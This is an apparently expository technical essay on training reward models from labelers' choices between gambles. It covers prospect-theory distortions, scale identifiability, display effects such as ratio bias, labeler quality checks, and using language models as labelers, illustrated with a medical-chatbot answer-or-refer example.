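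The developer can use different approaches for different answers. Under the five assumptions in the first table, the system should answer whenever the labeler states less than 95%, and refer whenever she states more than about 99.6%. The decision depends on the correction only between those figures, so labelers whose answers fall in that range should get a lottery equivalent or an interview.

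## Fitting a reward model to gamble choices

Correcting a labeler's answer by formula requires her indifference probability, which takes several questions per response to find. A developer can instead train the reward model directly on her choices between gambles, much as with ordinary comparisons. The training then has to estimate how good each outcome is, how noisy her choices are, and how she distorts probabilities and losses.

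### The likelihood of a choice

Suppose gamble G gives outcome yᵢ with chance pᵢ, gamble H gives it with chance qᵢ, and r is the reward model. The expected rewards are

E(G) = Σ pᵢ r(yᵢ) and E(H) = Σ qᵢ r(yᵢ),

and the chance that the labeler picks G is

P(G) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (E(G) − E(H)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with expected reward in place of reward. The noise parameter is β, and a higher β means more consistent choices. A sure outcome is a gamble that gives one outcome with 100% probability, so the formula also covers ordinary comparisons.

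The training software needs only small changes. For each choice, it runs the reward model on every possible outcome, averages the rewards, weighted by the stated probabilities, and adjusts the model to make the recorded choice more probable. In the medical example, suppose the labeler picks advice to see a doctor (B) over a gamble with a 97% chance of a correct answer (A) and a 3% chance of a dangerous error (C). Training on this choice pushes B's reward up, A's down 97% as hard, and C's down 3% as hard.

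### Fixing the scale

Multiplying every reward by 10 and dividing β by 10 leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The data therefore determine only the product of β and the rewards, whether labelers compare sure outcomes or gambles. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, had the same problem when they inferred how much weight a user gives to several qualities of a response, and they solved it by making the weights add up to 1. Chen and Liu instead give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, as a standard gamble does with its anchors.

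Once the developer has fixed the anchors, they have to leave β free. If β were also fixed at 1, the model would predict that labelers choose A over C only 73% of the time. Shen and colleagues give the same reason for estimating the noise separately for each user.

Fixing the anchors adds no information about B. With sure comparisons, B's position between 0 and 1 would still depend on error rates, which are a weak basis for magnitudes. With a standard gamble, the formula becomes

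P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (p − u(B)))),

where p is the chance of A. B's utility is now the value of p at which the labeler takes the gamble half the time, and β is how sharply her choices change around that point. Suppose she takes the gamble 20% of the time when p is 93% and 80% of the time when it is 99%. The midpoint is 96%, so u(B) is 0.96. Her log-odds rise by 2.77 over a range of 0.06, so β is about 46.

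Chen and Liu work out when such a fit has a unique answer. With three outcomes, the developer needs questions with at least two different chances of A. If every question used a 95% chance, the answers would show whether B is worth more than 0.95, but their log-odds would give only the product β × (0.95 − u(B)). The developer couldn't distinguish a consistent labeler who values B slightly above 0.95 from an erratic labeler who values B much more.

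The fit also breaks down if some set of utilities explains every choice, because the likelihood then keeps improving as β grows. Chen and Liu handle this by capping β. One labeler's answers to a single bisection always cause this problem. Each new question falls inside the range her earlier answers left open, so she can't contradict herself, however careless she is. To estimate noise, the developer has to repeat some questions or ask some outside that range. If the choices are so erratic that no allowed utilities give the chosen options a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones, the best β is 0, and the model treats every answer as a coin flip.

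Even a unique fit can be imprecise. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) simulated a decision maker whose beliefs and utilities were both unknown. Including choices with stated probabilities made the utilities identifiable in principle, but with the total number of choices held fixed, it narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1%. Helzner did not choose the gambles to be informative about utilities and leaves that to future work.

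Gambles near the labeler's indifference point give the most information about u(B). For the labeler with a β of 46, an answer to a question 0.05 away from that point carries about a third as much information as an answer at the point, and an answer to a question at 50% carries almost none. With 20 answers at 93% and 20 at 99%, the 95% interval for u(B) would run from 0.943 to 0.977, which includes 0.95. It would take about 120 answers to show that B is worth more than 0.95.

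The model needs to account for misclicks separately from β. With a β of 46, the predicted chance that a labeler picks C over A is almost zero, so a single misclick would greatly lower the fitted β. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that labelers answer at random 10% of the time also solves this problem. The predicted chance of picking C over A then never falls below 5%, so one misclick barely affects the fit.

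### Adding probability weighting and loss aversion

To allow for distortions, the developer replaces expected reward with a prospect-theory value,

V(G) = Σ πᵢ × v(r(yᵢ) − r₀),

and leaves the rest of the likelihood unchanged. Here πᵢ is the decision weight of outcome i, r₀ is the reference point, and v gives losses λ times the weight of gains. After training, the developer keeps r and discards the weights and v, so the system maximises expected reward without copying the distortions.

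The developer now has to use the labelers' choices to estimate the rewards separately from β, λ, the shape of the weighting curve, the reference point and any curvature in v. For written answers, some of this is impossible. If the labeler sees every outcome as a gain over C, a curved v with one reward model predicts the same choices as a straight v with another, so the developer may as well make v straight and include the curvature in r. Curvature is easier to separate from reward when outcomes are amounts of something and the developer has some other reason to think that reward is proportional to the amount.

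Adding more standard gambles doesn't separate probability weighting from utility either. Each new response adds one indifference probability and one unknown utility, so there are always at least as many unknowns as answers. A lottery equivalent helps separate them. Suppose the labeler who states 97% in the standard gamble also compares a 50% chance of B with some chance of A, where both gambles otherwise give C. The table uses Tversky and Kahneman's estimates and assumes that, without a sure outcome as a reference point, she sees A and B as gains over C.

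| Assumption about the labeler | B's utility | Chance of A that matches a 50% chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.97 | 48.5% |
| Loss aversion only | 0.93 | 47% |
| Probability weighting only, all gains | 0.84 | 37% |
| Both, starting from B | 0.82 | 35% |

The second question would easily reveal probability weighting of this size but would hardly reveal loss aversion, because 48.5% and 47% are too close for most labelers to tell apart. Measuring λ would take more questions that clearly mix gains with losses.

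Researchers who fit prospect theory to choices about money have similar trouble. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* describes a test by Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, who simulated choices from known parameters and then tried to recover those parameters from the choices. Loss aversion was hard to recover because it and the curvature for losses both describe how people treat losses. Balcombe and Fraser (2025), in *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods*, warn that as such models become more flexible, many combinations of parameters can fit the choices about equally well.

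Balcombe and Fraser also let the noise differ between gambles over gains, gambles over losses and gambles that mix them. People's choices were most predictable for gains, so using a single β for all questions would probably be wrong. The weighting curve Balcombe and Fraser estimated for gains was a weaker version of Tversky and Kahneman's, but the curve for losses bent strongly the opposite way. A developer who simplified the fit by fixing the loss curve at Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates could therefore shift the fitted rewards in the wrong direction.

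### Tests with simulated and real people

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested this kind of joint fit on a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. The robot could take one of seven actions, such as stopping or turning left. They ran 50 simulations of each action in each scene and treated the results as a gamble. The reward was a weighted sum of five features: distance from pedestrians, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress towards the goal, smoothness of the path and number of collisions.

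Tung and colleagues simulated three kinds of users comparing pairs of actions. One kind followed expected utility. The other two followed prospect theory, one with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates and the other with stronger distortions, including a λ of 3. They then trained two learners on the comparisons. One assumed that users followed expected utility, and the other estimated the reward weights and the prospect-theory parameters together.

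Each learner had lower regret on new scenes when its assumptions matched the user. The prospect-theory learner's extra parameters made learning less efficient when users followed expected utility. With users who followed prospect theory, its regret fell steadily with more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected-utility learner accounted for these users' caution by distorting the reward. For instance, if a user overweights the chance of a collision, the learner could overestimate how bad the user thinks collisions are.

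These results are a useful check that the joint fit can work, but they don't show that it recovers the sizes of rewards. Regret compared the learner's chosen action with the simulated user's choice, so a learner could do well by copying the user's distortions. Tung and colleagues don't report how close the fitted weights came to the true ones. They also put the 1992 parameters into a different weighting formula, which gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of 0.057 instead of 0.040. This makes the simulated users more sensitive to rare losses than the original estimates imply. Fifty simulations are also too few for very rare accidents. If an action causes a collision once in 500 runs, about 90% of 50-run samples will contain no collision.

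Tung and colleagues have not yet tested the method on people. The earlier human evidence comes from *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), which tests whether prospect theory helps a robot predict what people will do. The rewards were known in advance, so the robot didn't have to learn them.

In the first study, 30 online participants imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they accelerated, they would get a $500 ticket if the light turned red, and if they stopped, they would pay a fine for returning the car late. The light turned red either 5% or 95% of the time. Kwon and colleagues also varied how much participants knew about this chance and whether they had eight seconds or unlimited time to decide. Most participants stopped in every condition, although accelerating had the higher expected reward when the chance of a red light was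 5%. On separate questions where one option was far better than the other, participants chose the better option 93% of the time, which confirmed that they understood the task.

Kwon and colleagues fitted a noisy expected-reward model and a prospect-theory model to these choices. They measured the mismatch between predicted and actual choices on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. The prospect-theory model averaged −5.7 and the noisy model −3.3. The difference came from the 5% condition, and the two models did about equally well at 95%.

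The second study had people and a robot arm stack cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while an unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most of the 50 online participants preferred the stable tower. The mismatch scores were −8.7 for prospect theory and −1.3 for the noisy model, which can never predict that most people will choose the option with the lower expected reward. In the lab, ten people built towers with the real robot and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used prospect theory to predict which cup they would take, they finished faster and its arm travelled a shorter distance.

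This is good evidence against treating people as noisy maximisers of expected points. It is weaker evidence for prospect theory, because a slightly curved utility function explains the cup choices equally well. If the value of points grew with their 0.95th power, the stable tower would be the better option. A developer learning rewards needs to know which explanation is right, because only the curved utility function changes the reward. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their model's extra parameters could overfit when data are scarce.

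No published study seems to have trained a language model's reward model on people's choices between gambles. The closest papers each do only part of this. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) fitted a utility function for money to each of 15 people from their answers to standard gambles. *Utility Engineering* (2025) presented gambles to language models to measure the models' own utilities, and found that larger models came closer to following expected utility theory. *Humanline* (2025) builds prospect theory's weighting of probabilities into language-model training, but takes the shape of the weighting curve from earlier research on people.

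### Combining gambles with ordinary comparisons

Gamble questions take longer to read than ordinary comparisons, and most developers already have many comparisons. It therefore makes sense to learn the order of the responses from the comparisons and use a few gambles to measure how far apart their rewards are.

*Regression with Comparisons* (Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) describes a method of this kind for predicting numbers such as house prices. It ranks all the items using comparisons and obtains a direct, noisy value for a few of them. It adjusts those values as little as possible to make them agree with the ranking, then gives every other item the value of the nearest measured item below it in the ranking. If the ranking is good enough, collecting eight times as many direct values cuts the typical squared error to about a quarter, however many features the items have. In a test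 with Airbnb listings, combining comparisons with direct price estimates gave better predictions than price estimates alone for the same amount of workers' time. For a reward model, utilities from gambles could replace the direct values.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose labelers have compared five responses to the medical question many times. They prefer A to B, B to a vague reply (M), and M to C, each 73% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry scores of these four responses are equally spaced. The fifth response (E), correct but incomplete, scores 40% of the way from B to A. The developer then asks gamble questions about B and M only, and finds utilities of 0.96 for B and 0.90 for M.

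| Response | Score from comparisons | Score rescaled to 0–1 | Utility after adding gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and full | 3.0 | 1.00 | 1 (anchor) |
| E, correct but incomplete | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.976 (interpolated) |
| B, see a doctor | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.96 (measured) |
| M, vague | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.90 (measured) |
| C, dangerous error | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0 (anchor) |

A system that gives A 95% of the time and C otherwise is worth 0.95. On the rescaled scores, it is worth more than a system that always gives E. Once the gamble choices are included, it is worth less, although nobody answered a gamble question about E. This result doesn't depend on the straight line used to place E, because E ranks above B and so must have a utility of at least 0.96.

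If the reward model is a neural network, the developer can first train it on the comparisons in the usual way to produce a score s, then fit an increasing curve g to the gamble choices, using g(s) as the reward in the likelihood above. The curve might need only five or ten parameters, so a few hundred gamble answers could be enough to fit it.

A simpler approach is to fit one reward to both kinds of data at once, with a separate β for each. Health economists do something similar when they value health states for the EQ-5D questionnaire, though they use time trade-offs instead of gambles. In *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago*, 1,079 adults each completed 10 time trade-offs and 12 ordinary comparisons. A joint model predicted the values of held-out health states better than the other models tried. *EQ-5D-5L*, a Romanian study, used one parameter of its joint model to convert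 scores from comparisons to a scale with death at 0 and full health at 1.

A single conversion factor assumes that the gaps implied by error rates are proportional to gaps in utility, which isn't true in the invented example. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons of each neighbouring pair among A, B, M and C, and 40 gamble answers each for B and M, split as in the earlier example. Fitting the gambles exactly would raise their log-likelihood by at most 15 over random guessing, but lower the comparisons' log-likelihood by about 195. The joint fit would therefore mostly follow the more numerous comparisons and stay close to equal spacing. Fitting the curve g afterwards avoids this, because the comparisons then don't affect the spacing between measured responses.

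The two-step method cannot correct errors in the ranking. If most labelers overlook a subtle error in a response and it ranks above B, no increasing curve can move it below B. So the developer should ask some gamble questions about responses that look good but might be dangerous, and retrain the score if the answers contradict the ranking.

Using one curve for all prompts also assumes that equal scores mean equal utilities across prompts, an assumption that comparisons within each prompt don't support. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets labelers reject all the responses to a prompt, which sets a zero point for each prompt so that a positive reward means "good enough". But what counts as good enough varies between prompts, so linking their scales still requires gambles that involve more than one prompt.

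### When labelers differ

Standard training fits one reward to choice rates averaged over all labelers, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes. This can make disagreement between labelers look like noise. Suppose half the labelers value B at 0.90 and half at 0.98, and none makes mistakes. For any chance of A between 90% and 98%, half will take the gamble and half will take B. A single curve fitted to all their choices would describe one very inconsistent labeler who values B at about 0.94, though none of the actual labelers does.

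The developer can instead fit a separate β, λ and weighting curve for each labeler while keeping one reward for everyone. This assumes that labelers agree on how good or bad the outcomes are and differ only in how they answer. If one labeler really thinks dangerous errors are worse than the others do, the fit may attribute this to loss aversion and remove it from the reward, which is a serious risk in a system meant to avoid disasters. Fitting separate utilities for each labeler as well avoids this assumption, but then each labeler has to answer several forms of question so that the fit can separate her values from her distortions.

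Few labelers will answer enough questions for a separate fit. A hierarchical model helps because it treats their parameters as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates at the same time. Suppose λ averages 2 across labelers with a standard deviation of 1, and one labeler's answers alone suggest 4 with a standard error of 1. Her estimate would then be about 3, or 3.6 if more answers reduced the standard error to 0.5. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* found that such methods made estimates of individual risk parameters significantly more reliable. Feng, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets*, also allowed for differences between people when they combined time trade-offs and comparisons from 996 members of the English public.

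Even when labelers differ, a single system needs a single reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the usual choice model then also assumes a way of combining their preferences. Setting C to 0 and A to 1 for every labeler assumes that the difference between C and A matters equally to all of them, and we can't test this from their choices.

Other ways of setting the scale make different assumptions. The developer could instead fix β at 1 for everyone, let the rewards vary in size and average them. A labeler whose β would otherwise have been 80 would then have four times the influence of one whose β would have been 20, although consistency doesn't show how much someone cares.

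The assumption can change what the system does. If the step from C to A matters equally to both halves of the group, their average value for B is 0.94 and the system should answer. If the step matters twice as much to the half who value B at 0.98, the weighted average is 0.953 and the system should refer. The decision changes once the step matters more than about 1.7 times as much to that half as to the other. A developer can calculate this ratio from the fitted utilities and then judge whether people plausibly differ that much.

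## Running the labelling and checking the answers, with people or language models

Training software will fit a reward to any set of choices, even those of a labeler who misread every gamble. So before trusting the labels, a developer should find out how the labelers learned the task, what they saw on screen, and how well they did on questions meant to catch mistakes.

### Teaching people the task

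Pinto-Prades, Martinez-Perez and Abellán-Perpiñán (2006), in *The influence of the ratio bias phenomenon*, trained their participants carefully. A week before the experiment, they gave each of 200 economics students in Murcia a practice gamble to answer at home. Each student then explained the answer to an interviewer, who went through the task again until satisfied that the student understood it. During the experiment, students confirmed each final answer before moving on.

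A company with thousands of labelers can't interview them all, but it can ask each one to type a sentence explaining a practice answer. It can also ask a few factual questions about the medical gamble, such as how many of the 100 patients get the dangerous error, whether anyone knows beforehand which patients they will be, and what happens to the patient under Option 1.

Many labelers will get at least one of these questions wrong, as most of Oprea's participants did. Bernheim and colleagues found that correcting such errors doesn't always clear up the misunderstanding. The developer should keep each labeler's first answers and fit the reward twice, with and without the labelers who failed. If the two rewards give different systems the higher score, those labelers need more training before anyone relies on the result.

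### How the screen shows the risk

The students in Murcia chose between living with a health problem and taking a treatment that would either cure or kill them. Half saw the risk as a number of deaths among 100 patients, and half as a number among 1,000. Both groups also saw how many would recover and pictures of human figures.

For a condition that caused some problems with walking and self-care, the first group accepted a 21% risk of death on average and the second 9.8%, which gave utilities of 0.79 and 0.90. For the worst of the four conditions, the utilities were 0.39 and 0.48. The two groups had rated the conditions similarly on a simple scale beforehand, so the difference probably came from the numbers on the screen. Pinto-Prades and his co-authors suggest that people attend to the number of deaths and neglect the total, which makes 50 deaths in 1,000 seem worse than 5 in 100.

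Experts also respond differently to the same probability when it is written differently. Pinto-Prades and colleagues cite a study in which 40% of clinicians refused to discharge a psychiatric patient after reading that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence. When the text said 2 of every 10, only 20% refused.

An effect of this size could easily reverse the decision about the medical chatbot. Suppose a labeler accepts 8 dangerous errors among 100 patients. Advice to see a doctor (B) is then worth 0.92, and the chatbot should answer. If the question used 1,000 patients instead, and her accepted risk fell in the same proportion as the students' did, she would accept only about 37 errors. B would then be worth 0.96, and the chatbot should refer patients to a doctor. Developers will be tempted to use the larger total because whole percentages are too coarse for responses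 near the top of the scale.

Answers can still depend on whether risks are given out of 100 or out of 1,000 when people compare one gamble with another. In a second experiment, 360 members of the Spanish public imagined a road injury and compared two treatments. One left 1% of patients with a serious injury and the rest with a milder one. The other returned most patients to normal health within days but left more patients with the serious injury. People who saw numbers out of 100 accepted a 37% risk of the serious injury with the second treatment, while those who saw numbers out of 1,000 accepted 17.6%. If the serious injury is worth 0 and normal health 1, these answers put the milder injury at 0.64 and 0.83.

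The wording of the questions may be partly responsible for this effect. In four experiments, Passerini, Macchi and Bagassi (2012, *A methodological approach to ratio bias*) found that the usual way of asking such questions increases the effect, because it misleads people about the aim of the task and makes them overlook that the ratios are equal. Clearer instructions might help, although the precautions in Murcia didn't eliminate the effect. A developer can at least use the same total in every question, so that responses remain comparable, and give a random tenth of the labelers a different total to see how much it changes their answers.

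Describing the gambles in words instead of numbers would be worse. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) studied 1,000 choices between gambles that a language model had described without figures. In one, the first option paid 1 for sure, and the second paid 5 with a 23% chance and 2 otherwise. The second always pays more, so anyone who sees the numbers should take it. But the descriptions presented the first option as consistent and the second as one for risk-takers, so a sensible reader could choose either. Researchers can't convert an answer to such a question into a utility, because they don't know what probability the reader had in mind.

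### Reading about a risk and living with it

A labeler may only read that 5 in 100 patients come to harm, whereas a nurse learns this risk by seeing hundreds of such patients. In laboratory experiments, people who learn the odds by trying the options often choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. People who read the odds tend to do the opposite, as prospect theory predicts. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

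Small samples are part of the explanation. If a system makes a dangerous error in 5% of conversations and labelers each read 20 of them, about 36% of the labelers will see no errors. A developer who wants labelers to learn from experience how the system behaves should show them errors in their true proportion, such as 5 in 100 conversations, and also state the rate.

Economists usually pay participants according to their choices, to give them a reason to think. That works for gambles over money, but researchers can't put a patient in hospital because a labeler chose that gamble. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2026), in *Hypothetical Bias in the SG and TTO*, instead paid people for honest answers to standard gambles and time trade-offs. They used the Bayesian truth serum, in which each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. An answer scores well if it is more common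 than people predicted. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* gives the score as the logarithm of the ratio of the actual share to the average predicted share. If 30% of people give an answer and the average prediction was 20%, the answer scores log(1.5), or 0.41. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

The payments made no difference to individual choices or average utilities among 498 Dutch students and 1,298 American adults. This is reassuring evidence that people will answer hypothetical questions honestly. But the scheme is hard to explain to participants, as Baillon and his co-authors acknowledge, and nobody's health depended on the answers. Fitzgerald (2026) argues more generally, in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, that studies which find no significant difference between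 real and hypothetical stakes don't identify the biases that matter. For instance, real consequences might leave the average answer unchanged but alter the gap between answers to two forms of a question, and a developer might be using that gap to estimate loss aversion.

Labelers have another reason to answer differently from patients: they rarely live with the outcomes they judge. A labeler loses nothing by referring every patient or by gambling with all of them. If the company pays per question, her main incentive is to finish quickly. The most direct check is to give the same gambles to some people who might use the chatbot and compare their answers with the labelers'.

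### Checks on the answers

Some questions should have a right answer. For example, one option could give 95 patients a correct answer (A) and 5 a dangerous error (C), while the other gives 90 patients A and 10 patients C. A labeler who picks the second option has misread the question or isn't paying attention. A single failure is weak evidence of a careless labeler, since someone who answers at random only 10% of the time will still fail one such question in 20. If there are four such questions, that person has an 81% chance of passing them all, compared with 6% for someone who always answers at random.

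A variation tests how labelers read proportions by asking them to choose between a system that makes 9 dangerous errors among 100 patients and one that makes 1 among 10. The first is safer, but a labeler who counts errors and ignores the total will prefer the second. If she passes the plain version but fails this one, she needs a clearer display rather than a warning about carelessness.

*Repeated questions* measure how consistent a labeler's answers are. The software might ask the same question an hour later with the options in the opposite order. The labeler in the earlier fitting example valued B at 0.96 and had a noise parameter of 46. If the gamble gives a 96% chance of A, she will change her answer half the time even if she reads carefully, because the two options are worth the same to her. If it gives an 86% chance, she should change her answer only about 2% of the time, so a change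 suggests that she was inattentive or has no real view. If she keeps choosing the same side of the screen when the options are swapped, she is probably clicking without reading.

A labeler's answers to direct and chained gambles should agree if she follows expected utility. A labeler who values B at 0.9 but gives losses 2.25 times the weight of gains will answer about 95% when asked directly. If she values a vague reply (M) at 0.75, chaining the question through M gives about 97%. Careless mistakes would make the chained figure sometimes higher than the direct one and sometimes lower. A gap that is always in the same direction points to loss aversion or probability weighting, so excluding the labeler won't help. The developer needs to correct her answers or change the question.

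*Held-out gambles* test whether the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fit. If standard gambles put B at 0.96 and M at 0.90, a system that gives each of them half the time is worth 0.93. The labeler should prefer it to one that gives A 85% of the time and C otherwise. If she usually doesn't, the utilities don't describe her preferences, even if she answered every earlier question consistently.

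A labeler's consistency limits how well a model can predict her choices. If she gives the same answer to 80% of repeated questions and is equally error-prone on all of them, even a perfect model would predict only about 89% of her choices. Marantz and Plonsky tested how well models predict which option most people in a group choose. They held back 104 of 1,039 problems with numerical gambles for the test. A version of GPT-4o trained on the other problems was right 89% of the time, as was a model that combined machine learning with psychological theory.

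### Whether the labels are preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should ask whether labels reflect preferences before asking how to combine them. Labelers with no view still have to choose an answer, which produces what survey researchers call a non-attitude. Others form a preference on the spot that depends on what the question brings to mind, and some may misread the task. In the training data, all of these labels look the same as those from a labeler with a stable preference.

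Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for people who had scored the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot replies, 20% of 683 pairs of repeat scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot greets them back. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful prompts are, 17% of the pairs of scores for differently worded prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

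The researchers classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given different scores to identical exchanges. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be preferences formed on the spot. These shares don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general, because the researchers chose the cases for their inconsistency and had to judge whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

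Inconsistent labelers do more than add random noise that cancels out in a large dataset. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the labelers gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent labelers, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

This doesn't show that the filtered labels are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtered labels would produce a better reward model. The scale may explain part of the result. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency could favour severe labelers over careful ones.

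Gambles carry the same danger. A labeler who always takes the sure outcome never contradicts herself on a repeated question, so a filter based only on repeats would keep her. It might also remove people who think hard about close choices. This would raise B's measured utility and make the system more cautious. But she would fail a question that offers A with certainty against B. It is therefore safer to exclude people for failing questions with a right answer, and to use repeats to estimate noise. Labelers should also be able to say that they have no preference, as they could in Christiano and colleagues' original experiments.

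Consistency checks can't detect a labeler who reliably answers a different question from the one asked. For example, one person may judge how helpful a reply is by the information in it, and another by the emotional support it offers. The simplest way to find out what labelers are judging is to ask a sample of them to explain their choices.

### Language models choosing between gambles

Language models can answer thousands of questions about gambles in an afternoon, and developers already use them to compare sure outcomes. Developers can judge the models' answers by how well they fit expected utility. In *Utility Engineering*, researchers asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, drawn from a set of 500. They presented each pair in both orders and used the choice rates to fit a utility to each outcome. They then fitted utilities to gambles in the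 same way and compared each gamble's utility with the average utility of its outcomes.

The gap between the two figures shrank as the models became larger, even for gambles that didn't state the chances. One such gamble was a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election, where a model has to estimate how likely each candidate is. For these gambles, the gap had a correlation of −0.68 with models' scores on a standard knowledge test. The utilities were calculated from choice rates by assuming that the noise followed a normal curve, so the close fit in larger models supports that assumption and expected utility together.

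A language model's utilities can be consistent and still be bad. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. More capable models also had more similar utilities, so several models provide less independent evidence than the same number of people might.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether language models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied them more often than models that didn't. The paper also examined one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. When choosing between a sure sum and a gamble, Qwen3-4B switched almost exactly where the sure sum equalled the gamble's average payoff. It weighted probabilities nearly correctly and showed little loss aversion. However, it almost always preferred a known 50% chance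 to an unknown chance, even though the prompt gave no reason to think the unknown chance was worse.

A few words in the prompt could greatly change how much risk the model took. When told to act afraid, it almost stopped gambling, and when told to act angry, it accepted gambles with a lower average payoff than the guaranteed amount. So if a developer asks a model to answer as "a worried patient", the word "worried" could affect how cautious its choices are.

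Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found that larger and newer models, though not all of them, similarly tended to choose the option with the higher average payoff. They gave nine chat models a choice between a sure amount and an even gamble, with gains and losses of up to £12. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount and at most 10% when it was lower. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 84% and 11%. GPT-4o-mini took 54% of the gambles with the lower average. When the averages were equal, most models preferred the sure amount. Estimates of loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, well below Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 for people.

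The same models also rated how good or bad each outcome would feel, from −50 to 50. When they rated one outcome at a time, they often gave even small sums near-extreme ratings, and eight of the nine gave gains more weight than equal losses. When two models rated all the outcomes in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. The ratings didn't reliably explain the models' choices any better than the amounts of money did. If a developer asked a model how bad a dangerous error would feel, the answer might depend heavily on what else was in the prompt.

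These choices between sums of money are a weak test of a model, because it can get them right by multiplying and adding. The medical gamble has no sums to average, so the model has to supply its own values for B and C, and getting the money questions right doesn't show that those values are sensible. The checks for people also need adjusting. A model set to give its most likely answer will give the same answer each time it's asked the same question, so the developer should reword the question and swap the options instead of asking it again unchanged.

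### Matching people's choices

A developer may want a model to choose as people would, with the same caution. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, tested whether models do this, using gambles that people in four cities had already answered. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each person's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked them to answer as that person. They then estimated risk aversion from the answers on a scale where 0 means risk-neutral and higher numbers mean more caution.

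| City and number of people | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong, 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka, 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing, 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The first gamble in Sydney was an even chance of 20 or 0.5 units of money. At the average values in the table, it would be worth 7.3 to the people, 5.6 to o1-mini and 1.7 to GPT-4o. Song and colleagues conclude that both models are generally more cautious than people, but o1-mini was less cautious than the people in Hong Kong. The prompts also told the models to compare expected values, which the people may not have had in mind. In Nanjing, asking GPT-4o in Chinese instead of English raised its estimate from 0.36 to 0.95, further from the people's 0.13.

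*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 language models could predict what share of people would choose each answer in 20 datasets. On a scale where 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Models did better on opinion surveys than on moral dilemmas or choices between gambles. They did worse when predicting the answers of a particular group, such as people with a certain level of religious practice. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and scores rose with model size, so current models may do considerably better.

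Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on this task fell slightly, to 39.5, when it reasoned first. Hu and colleagues suspect that reasoning leads the model to predict overly rational choices for people who rely on rules of thumb. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning brought models' choices closer to maximizing expected utility. A developer may therefore have to choose between a consistent labeler and one that resembles people.

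Training a language model on people's answers is a more promising way to make its answers resemble theirs. In Marantz and Plonsky's experiment with gambles described in words, GPT-4o trained on 900 such choices made predictions with about 30% less squared error than the best predictions from a model acting as a participant without this training. Adding people's choices between numerical gambles to the training reduced the error a little further.

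### Whose attitude to risk the labels carry

When people do the labelling, the reward reflects their caution about risks to strangers, plus any effects of the display and the filtering. With a language model, the source of the attitude to risk is harder to identify. A reasoning model with a neutral prompt will probably be close to risk-neutral about money, with a slight preference for certainty, and that attitude comes from its training. If the model is playing a character, its attitude depends on the character's description and even on the language of the prompt. Whether people or models do the labelling, the patients have had no say in how much risk the chatbot should take with them.

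A developer can't remove risk attitude from the reward just by choosing a labeler that is risk-neutral about money. That neutrality doesn't determine where B lies between A and C, and the model's answer to that question mixes values with risk attitude, as a person's does.

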